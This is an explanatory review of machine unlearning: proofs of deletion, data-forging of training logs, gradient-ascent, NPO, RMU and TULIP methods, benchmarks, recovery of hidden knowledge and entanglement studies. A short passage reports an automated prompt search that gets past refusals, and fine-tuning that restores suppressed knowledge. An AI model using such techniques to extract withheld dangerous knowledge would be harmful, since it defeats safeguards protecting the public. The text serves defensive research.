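These guarantees describe procedures, but someone who asked for deletion may see only the finished model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that inspecting the weights cannot prove that a developer removed the data, because training on other data could have produced the same weights.

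For example, training on the three data points A, B and C gives weights of 4/3 and 4/3. Training on two other examples, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a target of 4/3 each, gives exactly the same weights, so someone who sees only the weights can't tell whether A was in the training data.

A developer could also offer a training log that lists the saved weights and the batch of examples behind each step. A verifier can repeat a step and check that it leads to the next saved weights. But different batches can produce the same step. With half the squared error as the loss and weights at (0, 0), a batch of A and B has an average gradient of (−½, −½), and so does a single example with inputs (1, 1) and target ½. A dishonest developer could therefore keep the model and list that example in the log instead of A and B, which Thudi and colleagues call forging.

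They tried this on a small network trained on handwritten digits. For each step that used the unwanted example, they drew many random batches from the rest of the data and chose the one that best reproduced the step. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged step produced weights that differed from the recorded ones by only about 0.000001. Large batches make forging easier because their average gradients vary less from batch to batch.

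Later work suggests that a careful verifier could catch these forgeries. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the small differences between honest repeats of the same training step, which arise, for example, because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. The errors from existing forging methods were often several orders of magnitude larger. Suliman and colleagues also show that exact forgeries can exist in principle, but that finding one made of valid images, with every pixel value between 0 and 255, is hard. They suspect that it may be computationally infeasible even for simple linear models.

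This reply makes training logs more useful as evidence, but it doesn't help someone who has only the weights. That person can sometimes tell that deletion failed. If a model outputs somebody's driver's licence number and no other copy was in the training data, its developer has not removed the record. However, the record may still have influenced a model that doesn't output the number.

Thudi and colleagues also say that forging makes it ill-defined to attribute a fault to particular data without further assumptions about training. This seems too strong for a developer with reliable records. Although other data could have produced the same weights, the developer can still ask what would have happened without the data it actually used. The problem remains for an outsider who can't trust the records.

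### What an audit would check

Thudi and colleagues conclude that an audit has to examine the procedure. The developer must use an algorithm that has the claimed property, and must show that it ran the algorithm correctly on the right data. A certificate covers only the first requirement. For SISA, an auditor could check that the developer fixed the assignment of examples to shards before training, restarted the right model from a checkpoint saved before it trained on the deleted example, and left that example out of the new run.

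Cryptography may allow a developer to prove such things without revealing the data or the weights. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a system of this kind for unlearning, with defences against two known forging methods. A developer could prove that it ran a training step correctly even if the batch was forged, so Thudi and colleagues think an audit would also need rules about where the data came from. Checking all this would probably cost too much for an ordinary user, so they suggest a regulator could do it on users' behalf.

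## How do cheaper unlearning methods work, and do they erase or hide?

Retraining a large language model costs too much to repeat for every deletion, so developers who try unlearning mostly use approximate methods that come without a certificate. These methods start from the finished model and continue training it for a short time, usually with a loss of the form

forget loss + λ × retain loss.

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at reproducing the forget set, and the retain loss falls as it gets better on the retain set. The coefficient λ sets the balance between them. This training can greatly reduce unwanted answers, but studies from 2025 and 2026 often find that the knowledge behind those answers is still in the weights.

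### Running training backwards

Ordinary training lowers −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the training text. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, lowers log p on the forget set instead. Adding ordinary training on the retain set gives a method called gradient difference, or GradDiff, which minimises the average of

log p(forget text) − λ log p(retain text).

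Even with a single token, gradient ascent keeps taking large steps after the token has become very unlikely. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, and the unwanted one has a score z and a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of log p with respect to z is 1 − p. In ordinary training, this slope shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. In gradient ascent, p approaches 0, so the steps grow towards their maximum size and stay there. With a learning rate of 1, a token that has already fallen to a probability of 0.01 loses about 100 more points of score over the next 100 steps, reducing its probability to around 10⁻⁴⁵.

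The probability doesn't need to be that low, and each of those steps changes weights that other answers depend on. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. In their tests, the model's usefulness quickly dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish.

With equal weighting, the retain term resists strongly only after the retained answers have already become worse. If the model gives a retained token a probability of 0.99, the retain loss pulls on that token's score with a strength of only 0.01, while the forget loss pushes with a strength of almost 1. A developer can stop early, before the collapse, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern in when to stop.

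### Damping the push

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, replaces log p with a forget loss that cannot fall below zero:

(2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β).

Here p₀ is the probability that the model gave to the same answer before unlearning, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The slope of this loss is the slope for gradient ascent multiplied by

2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β).

The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks as p falls below p₀. The table shows how hard each method pushes down the score of the single token when p₀ = 0.9 and β = 1.

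| Probability of the unwanted token | Push from gradient ascent | NPO's multiplier | Push from NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

From a probability of 0.01, another 100 steps of NPO lower the score by about 1.2 points, compared with 100 points for gradient ascent, and 1,000 steps of NPO lower it by about 3.1. Zhang and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds for logistic regression when the forgotten examples have little in common. The weights drift in proportion to the number of steps with gradient ascent, but only to the logarithm of that number with NPO. This slowdown depends on β, because NPO turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero.

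NPO judges success by comparison with the original model, which causes a different problem. Suppose one unwanted token starts at a probability of 0.9 and another at 0.01. The multiplier is 1 for both at the start, so NPO spends effort on a token that the model was hardly ever going to produce. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, found that NPO forgot strongly memorised answers badly as a result. Their version, SimNPO, drops p₀ and adjusts for the number of tokens in the answer, n:

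(2/β) log(1 + p^(β/n)).

For one-token answers with β = 1, the multiplier is now 2p/(1 + p), or 0.95 for the first token and 0.02 for the second. SimNPO also pushes less on long answers, which Fan and colleagues expected to be easier to forget.

Both methods lower the probability of particular wordings, but the model may still be able to give the same information in other words. In one test, the goal was to make a model forget an invented geologist named Hina Ameen. After SimNPO, the model's answer began differently from the training text but still gave her name.

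### Scrambling the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on activations instead of answers. Let h be the activations in one chosen layer, h₀ the activations that the original model would have had there, and u a random direction. RMU minimises

|h(forget text) − c·u|² + α |h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)|².

For text on the forbidden subject, the layers above the chosen one receive a meaningless pattern of strength c, but for any other text they should receive what they did before unlearning. The forget loss has a minimum, where h equals c·u, so training doesn't diverge as gradient ascent does. The method changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it.

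RMU can disturb a model's activations too broadly. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises it for ignoring which features the activations contain, even though wanted and unwanted knowledge overlap in them. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had already found that RMU's forerunner, CUT, could damage wanted knowledge. A model that had unlearned dangerous biology with CUT kept most of its college biology but lost much of its introductory virology.

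RMU can also fail to suppress the targeted information. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that the layer at which a model's answer becomes fixed varies widely across inputs, so any single layer is too early for some facts and too late for others. After RMU, the paper's model still named Hina Ameen and gave nonsense answers to some other questions.

### Moving away from the old weights

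Weight-divergence regularization has no forget loss in the usual sense. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, write its loss as

retain loss − λ × √(average of (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²),

where wᵢ⁰ is the value of weight i before unlearning. The model trains on the retain set while moving as far as it can from its old weights. The hope is that knowledge which nothing in the retain set supports will get lost on the way.

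*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) found that forgetting lasted longer when the unlearned model was far from the original in weight space. How long it lasted also depended on whether the models along a straight line between the two sets of weights still worked.

However, moving the weights far from the original doesn't guarantee that the model forgets anything. Swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections moves the weights a long way without changing any of the model's answers. The method also pushes equally hard however far the weights have moved, so only the retain loss limits the damage, and useful knowledge that the retain set doesn't cover is unprotected. In Wybitul and colleagues' experiments, the loss on retained text rose on a scale about a hundred times larger with this method than with RMU.

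### What the benchmarks measure

TOFU uses 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Since nobody had written about these authors before, the researchers can train a second model without the ones to be forgotten and use it as the standard for judging the first.

TOFU's main score, forget quality, compares the two models on the forget set. For each question, a "truth ratio" compares the probability a model gives to wrong answers with the probability it gives to a reworded right answer. A statistical test then checks whether the two models' truth ratios could plausibly come from the same distribution. The score is the test's p-value, and researchers usually count anything above 0.05 as a pass. A model can also fail by forgetting too much, because a model that gives every answer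 a probability of almost zero doesn't resemble one that never saw the author.

A pass means only that the test found no clear difference, which is more likely with fewer questions. The task of forgetting 1% of the authors has 40 questions, each giving one truth ratio per model. With that few, the two models' cumulative distributions can differ by up to about 30 percentage points at their widest gap and still pass. With the 400 questions of the 10% task, the limit is about 10 points. Part of the drop in scores on larger forget sets may therefore come from a stricter test.

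MUSE uses real news articles and books to measure whether a model can still recite the text, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether its behaviour reveals that the text was in its training data. The ideal score can be above zero. In tests by Fan and colleagues, a model retrained without the books still scored 28.9 on questions about them, compared with 58.3 for the original model. The model unlearned with SimNPO scored 0, so it did worse on these questions than the model retrained without the books.

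The WMDP benchmark tests whether unlearning has removed a capability. It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, covering material close to dangerous knowledge but leaving out the most sensitive parts. Each question has four options, so a model without the knowledge should score about 25%. The unlearning method uses papers and documents on the subject, but not the test questions. There is no retrained model for comparison, and a score of 25% could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it has lost the ability to pick the right letter. Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking general abilities as well.

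### Scores in 2026

Kim and colleagues tested the main methods and their own, TULIP, on newer models. For each input, TULIP estimates the layer at which the unwanted token becomes the model's top prediction. It then makes the activations at that layer perpendicular to the direction that the model decodes as that token. The TOFU columns give forget quality for an 8-billion-parameter model. The last two columns come from a 7-billion-parameter model after it had unlearned dangerous biology. The general-knowledge exam is MMLU, a standard benchmark.

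| Method | TOFU, 5% of authors | TOFU, 10% of authors | WMDP biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | – | 64.7% | 58.9% |
| GradDiff | 0.00 | 0.00 | 49.8% | 48.2% |
| NPO | 0.24 | 0.00 | 50.2% | 48.4% |
| SimNPO | 0.04 | 0.00 | 46.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU | 0.14 | 0.04 | 45.2% | 51.2% |
| TULIP | 0.89 | 0.72 | 37.0% | 52.8% |

None of the four established methods passed when the model had to forget 10% of the authors. All five methods left the biology score well above 25% and lowered the model's general knowledge score by at least six points.

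Older scores looked much better, but they are now out of date. In 2024, Fan and colleagues reported a forget quality of 0.99 for SimNPO and 0.79 for NPO on the 5% task, with an older model. In the same year, Li and colleagues reported that CUT lowered the biology score of the same 7-billion-parameter model to 29.3% and reduced its general knowledge score by only 1.5 points. The methods depend heavily on their settings, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than competing ones. The same caution applies to TULIP until other groups have tested it.

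### The right answers from the wrong model

All the headline scores measure outputs, and a model can have the right outputs without having lost anything. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, provide an unusually clear example, although they built their method, EASE, for another purpose. Let p be the probability that the original model gives to an answer, and let p_R be the probability that a retrained model would give to it. Then

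log p_R = log p − Δ,

where Δ is whatever the forget set contributed. EASE estimates Δ with two small assistant models and subtracts it each time the model answers. It had the best overall score in five of the six main TOFU settings that Cong and colleagues tested. With a perfect estimate of Δ, it would pass every possible test of outputs. Yet the original weights never change, and a copy of them without the correction would know everything it knew before.

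EASE addresses a weakness in methods that suppress or refuse answers. If such a method blocks too few wordings, paraphrases get through, and if it blocks too many, it also blocks answers that the retain set supports. For example, if a retrained model would still give a blocked group of answers a combined probability of 30%, a method that forces this below 5% is at least 25 percentage points away from the retrained model's probability.

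Researchers disagree about which methods are meant to erase knowledge. *SoK*, the 2025 survey of unlearning for language models, classifies gradient ascent and NPO as methods intended to remove knowledge and RMU as one intended to suppress it. Kim and colleagues take almost the opposite view, that gradient ascent and NPO change the model's outputs while RMU and similar methods target the knowledge itself. What remains in the weights afterwards matters more than the intention, and only further tests can show that.

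### Knowledge that comes back

Just as an edit can outweigh the layers that add 5 points to the score for "Seattle", unlearning can make a later layer subtract 8. The total is then −3 and the answer disappears, but the earlier layers still add 5, and anything that weakens the subtraction brings the answer back. We should expect this kind of hiding because the loss measures only the total, so training doesn't favor removing the 5 points over cancelling them.

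The best evidence that this happens comes from Siddiqui and colleagues' work with image classifiers. After unlearning, the models classified about 50% of the forget set correctly, the same as a model retrained without it. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the unlearned models further on the retain set alone. The models' accuracy on the forget set rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's stayed at 50%. If the retain set alone could explain the rise, the retrained model would have been just as accurate, so the unlearned weights must still have contained information about the forget set. The effect appeared with a wide variety of unlearning methods.

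Language models show similar reversals, though usually when the further training includes something related to the forgotten material. In LACUNA, for example, forgotten email addresses leaked after training on other people's details. Such results need a retrained model for comparison, because some of the recovery may be new learning.

Compression can also bring knowledge back. Developers often store weights less precisely to make a model cheaper to run, and the rounding can wipe out small changes made during unlearning. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found this, but their own results are mixed. On the 5% TOFU task, rounding to 4 bits per weight cut TULIP's forget quality from 0.89 to 0.30, which still passes. RMU's score rose from 0.14 to 0.35, and NPO's stayed at 0.24. Compression is a risk to test for, but it didn't consistently reverse unlearning.

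It is harder to establish what information remains readable inside a model. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of models after unlearning with CUT, and the probes did only slightly better than chance on WMDP questions. This is some evidence that CUT removes information, but a linear probe can miss information that another decoder would find, as it can with features in superposition.

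Kim and colleagues found that, in a model that had not unlearned anything, a middle layer's activations already determine the answer. A second model, which had never been trained on the forgotten authors, predicted 61% of the tokens in answers about them, since many of those tokens are ordinary words. When the researchers copied in the first model's activations at a suitable layer, the second model predicted all of the tokens. The later layers mostly read out an answer that earlier ones have formed, so an unlearning method that changes only the readout leaves the answer in place.

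### Other words and pictures

Rewording a question can bring out knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove, even without further changes to the weights. When Kim and colleagues reworded the TOFU questions, NPO's forget quality fell from 0.24 to 0.06, while TULIP's fell only from 0.89 to 0.81.

In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that accept both text and images. They chose 250 real people, places, works and organisations that the models could recognise by name and by picture. They then tried to make the models forget facts about these subjects, using either text alone or text with a picture in place of the name. The table shows the percentage of questions that one 8-billion-parameter model answered correctly before and after NPO, which caused the most forgetting of the four methods tested.

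| Questions | Before | After unlearning from text | After unlearning from text with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, naming the subject | 85.1 | 49.8 | 62.9 |
| Direct, showing a picture | 82.6 | 71.0 | 45.2 |
| Reworded, naming the subject | 82.0 | 55.6 | 66.3 |
| Two-step, naming the subject | 69.7 | 53.1 | 57.8 |
| About other subjects, by name | 82.3 | 67.4 | 69.8 |

Unlearning from text lowered the model's score by about 35 percentage points when the question named the subject, but by only about 12 when it showed a picture. For example, after unlearning Taylor Swift's birthplace from text, the model answered that it didn't know when the question named her, but answered "West Reading" when given her picture. Unlearning from pictures carried over better to text questions, though not fully.

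Rewording the questions made less difference. The model answered 55.6% of the reworded questions correctly and 49.8% of the direct ones, so direct questions already revealed most of what survived. The model also lost about 15 points on subjects it was supposed to remember. Testing only named questions would have overestimated the forgetting, and testing only pictures after unlearning from text would have shown hardly any.

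Based on findings like these, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) propose in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that developers declare in advance which routes to the information they will test, under which conditions, and for how long after the unlearning. A passed test then supports a claim about those routes only, and any untested route counts against the claim that the information was removed.

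### Making forgetting harder to reverse

Several groups have designed unlearning methods to survive further training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) noted that a few steps of fine-tuning could undo both refusals and unlearning, and proposed a training method called TAR to prevent this. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that methods based on distance in weight space resisted relearning better than any earlier method.

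*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) repeatedly mixes random values into the model's weights. If each round replaced a tenth of every weight's value with noise, about 12% of the original value would remain after 20 rounds. Enough rounds would turn the model back into an untrained one, so the method has to balance the mixing against keeping the model useful.

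The method in *Erase or Hide?* (2025) adds a penalty meant to stop unlearning from creating neurons that merely mask an answer. Only a narrow range of penalty weights made the unlearning hard to reverse and preserved the model's other knowledge. At a weight of 0.0001, further training easily reversed the unlearning. Weights of 0.001 and 0.01 made the model more resistant, but at 0.01 it began to lose knowledge it should have kept, and at 1.0 it did badly even on the retained examples used in training.

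TULIP's results suggest some of this conflict comes from intervening in the wrong place. When Kim and colleagues applied GradDiff at the layer TULIP selects for each input, the model's score on retained material rose from 0.80 to 0.94, about as high as the retrained model's. GradDiff still failed the test of forgetting by a wide margin. TULIP itself removes the unwanted answer only from the direction the model uses to produce its output. The information may survive in other directions, and TULIP's robustness to rewording and compression doesn't show whether further training would bring the answer back.

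### Distilling the unlearned model

Distillation goes further by discarding the old weights. A developer first makes a model stop giving the unwanted answers, then trains a new model, the student, to reproduce its outputs. The student starts from random weights and learns only from those outputs. In the "Seattle" example, the student learns a score of −3 directly. It never learns the 5 points that the old model was cancelling, so weakening part of the student can't reveal them.

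The random start matters because in subliminal learning, students picked up hidden traits mainly when they shared the teacher's starting weights. A student that starts from the old weights, or from a partly randomised copy of them, would take less compute to train but might keep some of the hidden knowledge.

Distillation can only be as thorough as the unlearning before it. If the old model still names Taylor Swift's birthplace when shown her picture, and the training data includes such questions, the student will learn the answer. Training a student from random weights also takes a lot of computation, so it loses much of the reduction in computation that made approximate methods attractive. But unlike retraining on filtered data, distillation doesn't require the developer to find every document from which the model learned the unwanted subject.

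Distillation doesn't amount to untraining either. The student's permitted answers come from a model that learned from the forget set, so the deleted examples may still have shaped them. Distillation is therefore better suited to removing a capability than to deleting somebody's records.

### When users can't reach the weights

Hiding may be enough if the developer keeps the weights and users can only send questions. Li and colleagues designed their method, CUT, for this situation. Refusals are a weak defence because some prompts can get around them, but if a model has unlearned the subject, there should be little to extract. In a small test with one biology and one cybersecurity question, an automated search for such prompts got answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps. After CUT, the model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps.

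This defence has gaps. The user who shows a picture instead of typing a name needs no access to the weights. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, which could restore the hidden knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that the company apply unlearning again after the customer's fine-tuning and before the model answers anyone. They acknowledge that CUT does not prevent relearning in models with public weights.

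Keeping the weights private also lets the developer offer two versions. Most users would get the unlearned model, while virologists or security professionals whose identity the developer has checked could use the full one. This reduces the harm from removing knowledge that defenders need as much as attackers do. But the full model would still contain that knowledge, so anyone who stole it from the developer's servers would have the knowledge too.

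### Privacy, copyright and dangerous knowledge

Privacy requests call for erasure. *SoK* notes that data-protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal. Hiding is also risky in practice. If a model only hides someone's address, the address could reappear after the developer compresses the model or updates it with unrelated data, even if no one is trying to recover it. Exact methods such as sharded training suit these requests best, because a good forget-quality score applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Xu and colleagues add that the same record may sit in a search index, a cache or an assistant's long-term memory, so even perfect unlearning of the weights may not remove every copy.

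In copyright disputes, the right standard depends on the complaint. If the complaint is that a model recites pages of a novel, blocking the recitation is enough, provided the block also works for reworded requests. If the author objects to training on the book, as the New York Times objected to training on its articles when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft, blocking the output doesn't resolve the complaint. Untraining would resolve it, even though the model could still know something about the book from other data.

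For dangerous knowledge, where the aim is capability removal, *SoK* suggests that suppressing the output may be enough. That is reasonable for a model behind an online service, if the suppression holds across phrasings, languages and images. It isn't enough for a model with public weights, which anyone can train further and the developer can't recall. For such a model, the useful measure is how much work it takes to restore the knowledge, compared with teaching it to a model that never had it.

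## Does entanglement cause the side effects of unlearning?

Unlearning often damages knowledge that the developer wanted to keep. One model, for example, lost introductory virology along with dangerous biology. Researchers have long suspected that this happens because the forget set and the retain set share features and weights. The suspicion is hard to test because forget sets that overlap more with the retain set usually differ from other forget sets in other ways too. The best evidence so far comes from a 2026 experiment that kept the data the same and changed the model. It suggests that overlap causes some of the damage but not all of it.

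### The entanglement score

The entanglement score of Zhao and colleagues uses the activations just before an image classifier's final layer. It divides the spread within the two sets by the distance between their centres:

ES = (spread of retain set + spread of forget set) / ½[(μ_R − μ)² + (μ_S − μ)²]

Here μ_R and μ_S are the centres of the retain set and the forget set, and μ is the centre of all the training data. The spread of a set is the average squared distance of its members from its own centre. The table gives three cases with one activation and two examples in each set.

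| Retain set | Forget set | Centres | Total spread | Separation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 4 and 6 | 1 and 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 4 | 2 and 6 | 2 and 4 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 0 and 6 | 2 and 4 | 3 and 3 | 10 | 0 | infinite |

In the first two rows, the score rises when the sets interleave, as it should. But in the third, the score is infinite because the centres coincide, even though a simple rule, "between 1 and 5", picks out the forget set perfectly. For the same reason, a large random sample of the training data gets a very high score.

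### Forget sets that are harder to remove

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a higher score makes unlearning harder on four combinations of image collection and network. For each, they sorted the training images by distance from the overall centre. The 3,000 furthest images formed a forget set with a low score, and images closer to the centre formed sets with medium and high scores. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the scores averaged 310, 1,077 and 1,612.

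They judged each result by comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set:

(1 − d_forget) × (1 − d_retain) × (1 − d_test),

where each d is the difference between the two models' accuracy on that set of images. A perfect match gives 1. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Method | Low entanglement | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.759 |
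| SCRUB | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.920 |
| Further training on the retain set | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.908 |
| Gradient ascent plus retain training | 0.941 | 0.920 | 0.800 |
| SalUn | 0.783 | 0.656 | 0.618 |
| Random labels | 0.767 | 0.663 | 0.443 |

Every method did worse on the high-entanglement set than on the low-entanglement one in all four combinations. The last two methods in the table, which teach the model wrong labels for the forget set, did worst on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues suggest that teaching the model a wrong class for a forgotten image also changes its answers for retained images with close activations.

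Their detailed results suggest a different problem: SalUn and random labels lost points mainly by forgetting too much. After unlearning the high-entanglement set, SalUn still classified 99.97% of the retained images correctly, but it got only 40.7% of the forget set right, compared with 77.3% for a retrained model. Random labels reduced accuracy on the forget set to 31.7%, with a smaller loss on retained images. A retrained model recognises many of the forgotten images because it has learned from similar ones, and training on wrong labels destroys that ability too. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, random labels again did worst, but SalUn did about as well as several other methods.

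Collateral damage increased with entanglement in some tests. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, one network still classified 98.9% of retained images correctly after plain gradient ascent on the low-entanglement set, but only 80.4% after the same procedure on the high-entanglement set.

These results can't isolate the effect of overlap, because the score fell even without unlearning, from 0.944 on the low-entanglement set to 0.759 on the high-entanglement set. Damage from unlearning can't explain that drop. The original model got every image in both sets right, while retrained models got 95.1% right in the low set and only 77.3% in the high set, so the original model had to change more to match them on the high set. The images in the high set were also more memorised, with an average memorisation score of 0.39, compared with 0.08 in the low set.

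When Zhao and colleagues grouped CIFAR-10 images by memorisation instead, the least memorised set had an entanglement score of about 21,000 and the most memorised set about 15,000. The least memorised set was nevertheless much easier for most methods to unlearn, so a high score is not enough to make unlearning hard. All these comparisons vary which images the model must forget, so they can't show what would happen if the same images overlapped less inside the model.

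### The same data in six models

Wybitul and colleagues varied the model instead. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, were the forget set. The retain set covered subjects such as history, geography and culture, and a third group covered topics close to biology, including medicine and chemistry.

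Wybitul and colleagues varied how much of each model's training used selective gradient masking, which directs what a model learns from biology articles into a small group of weights. They used it for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. As this share rose, biology became more separate from the retained subjects by three measures, including the entanglement score. The largest change came between 40% and 60%. The retained subjects also became more separate from the topics close to biology, but only a quarter to a third as much.

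Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model. None of the methods used information about how the models had been trained. One was a form of gradient ascent that acts most strongly on the tokens a model predicts most confidently, combined with training on the retain set. The others were weight-divergence regularization, which moves the weights far from their old values, and RMU, which scrambles activations. The researchers tried several settings of each method, with five random seeds per setting.

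The table compares the most entangled model with the most separated ones at equal forgetting, when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. At that point, the typical probability of the correct next token in a biology article is about two-thirds of what it was before unlearning. The damage is the rise in loss on the retained subjects.

| Method | Damage in the most entangled model | Order of the six models | Topics close to biology |
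|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much | Two clear groups, divided between 40% and 60% | About 4 times as much |
| Weight-divergence regularization | About 1.3 times as much | Expected trend, but overlapping errors | Expected order, but overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | Expected trend, except for the 20% model | No clear order |

With RMU, the 20% model did about as well as the most separated models, although it ranked among the entangled ones on the measures. RMU caused little damage, and Wybitul and colleagues think the differences on topics close to biology may therefore have been too small to detect. Those topics are a hard test because none of the methods protects them directly by training on them during unlearning.

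All six models learned from the same text, so biology is related to medicine and chemistry in the same ways in each, and the differences in damage must come from the models. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of forget sets, but Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training method may have changed more than entanglement. For example, the method concentrates biology in a few weights, which might make biology easier to remove even if its activations overlapped with those of other subjects as much as before. They also trained only one model at each level, so the five seeds measure variation between unlearning runs but not between training runs. Repeating the experiment with several models at each level, and with larger ones, would make the conclusion more secure.

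### How far the damage spreads

Ordinary models show a related pattern. For *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) wrote 352,961 questions on Wikipedia topics. These topics lie at increasing distances from 584 topics in a test of knowledge about dangerous biology. They measured distance by comparing the texts of the articles, so the topics near anthrax might include flu or vaccines. They tested eight versions of Llama-3-8B, each made with a different unlearning method.

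All eight lost the most accuracy on topics close to the target. With most methods, the loss shrank as topics became less related to the target, but with GradDiff and TAR it remained large even for distant topics. Earlier tests of the same models on a general-knowledge exam had shown only a small loss, because such exams contain few questions close to the target.

The curves were nearly identical for three other base models, and Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the pattern depends on the unlearning method rather than the model. This could still be consistent with the results from the six Wikipedia models, because developers of ordinary models don't try to separate subjects during training, so those models may all have similar overlap. Distance between articles also doesn't show why unlearning harms knowledge of a topic, since vaccines may share features with anthrax inside the model and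 also depend on some of the same facts.

Unlearning that damages knowledge of an unrelated subject is better evidence of accidental overlap. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of two researchers whose names often appear together but whose work has nothing in common. Removing knowledge of one may also suppress knowledge of the other. *PrivUn* (2026) found that unlearning some people's personal data affected other people's data in ways that did not follow explicit relationships such as social networks.

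Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, studied this effect as a security risk. They scored a model's answers about people, companies, medical terms and other entities from 0 to 1. When a legitimate request removed entities whose internal representations overlapped strongly with those of others, scores for those others fell by an average of 0.331, while scores for unrelated entities fell by 0.082. Random requests of the same size lowered scores for the first group by only 0.052. When asked what Nintendo was, one damaged model repeated the word "known".

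Many of the overlapping names seemed to have little in common, so a person checking the request would probably not notice the risk. The comparison is weakened because the random requests matched the others in size but not in how thoroughly the model forgot the entities they named. It also selects entities that already overlap instead of changing the overlap, so it is less direct evidence for the causal claim than the six Wikipedia models.

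Overlap can make forgetting easier. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, measured how closely the subjects of a prompt were connected in the Harry Potter books or in Wikipedia articles about US senators. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After unlearning with a method that taught the models generic answers, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent, they became negative, at −0.14 to −0.25, meaning the models were less likely to recall well-connected facts than poorly connected ones.

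Shah and colleagues suggest that such facts share weights with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly. But their measure describes connections in the text, so it is only a rough guide to which facts share weights in the network. When they rewrote prompts to raise or lower the connection score, recall changed in the expected directions. However, they raised the score by naming more people or things, which also gives the model more clues.

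### Protecting close neighbours

An average over the retain set can hide severe damage to a small part of it. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, therefore report results separately for the retained data most closely related to the data being forgotten. In one test, a classifier sorted CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad groups, and the aim was to make it stop recognising aquarium fish as fish. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on new images.

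| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| SCRUB | 7.0% | 54.8% | 75.4% |
| SalUn | 3.0% | 34.9% | 71.8% |
| DELETE | 0.7% | 2.8% | 82.1% |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 2.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |

DELETE almost wiped out the model's ability to recognise other fish. But only 4 of the 99 remaining kinds of image are fish, so average accuracy on retained images fell from about 85% to 79%.

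Cheng and colleagues' method has two stages. The first raises the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on distant retained data steady, and leaves out the close neighbours. The second trains the model on those neighbours again, but removes the part of each step that would change the loss on the forget set or the distant data.

How much this second stage can repair depends on the angle θ between the neighbours' gradient and the forget gradient. Removing the shared part leaves sin²θ of the step's immediate benefit to the neighbours, ignoring the distant data. About 90% of the benefit remains when the cosine of θ is 0.31, 19% when it is 0.9, and none when the gradients point in the same direction. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves a related result, that a small step along any direction where the two objectives conflict strongly can't improve one without worsening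 the other.

Constraining only the *average* forget loss let the model relearn the aquarium fish that most resembled other fish, while its loss on the rest rose and kept the average steady. Accuracy on the forgotten training images climbed from 0% to about 19%. Cheng and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in the whole distribution of losses. In a harder test on face photographs, where the forget set differed from its neighbours only in age and glasses, accuracy on the neighbours still fell from 89.9% to 75.1%.

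These results show that a developer can avoid much of the damage without changing how the original model was trained. But the method needs examples of the neighbours, and a developer wouldn't think to protect Nintendo while removing an apparently unrelated name. It is also designed to make the model fail on the forget set, which differs from untraining because a model retrained without aquarium fish would probably still recognise many of them as fish.

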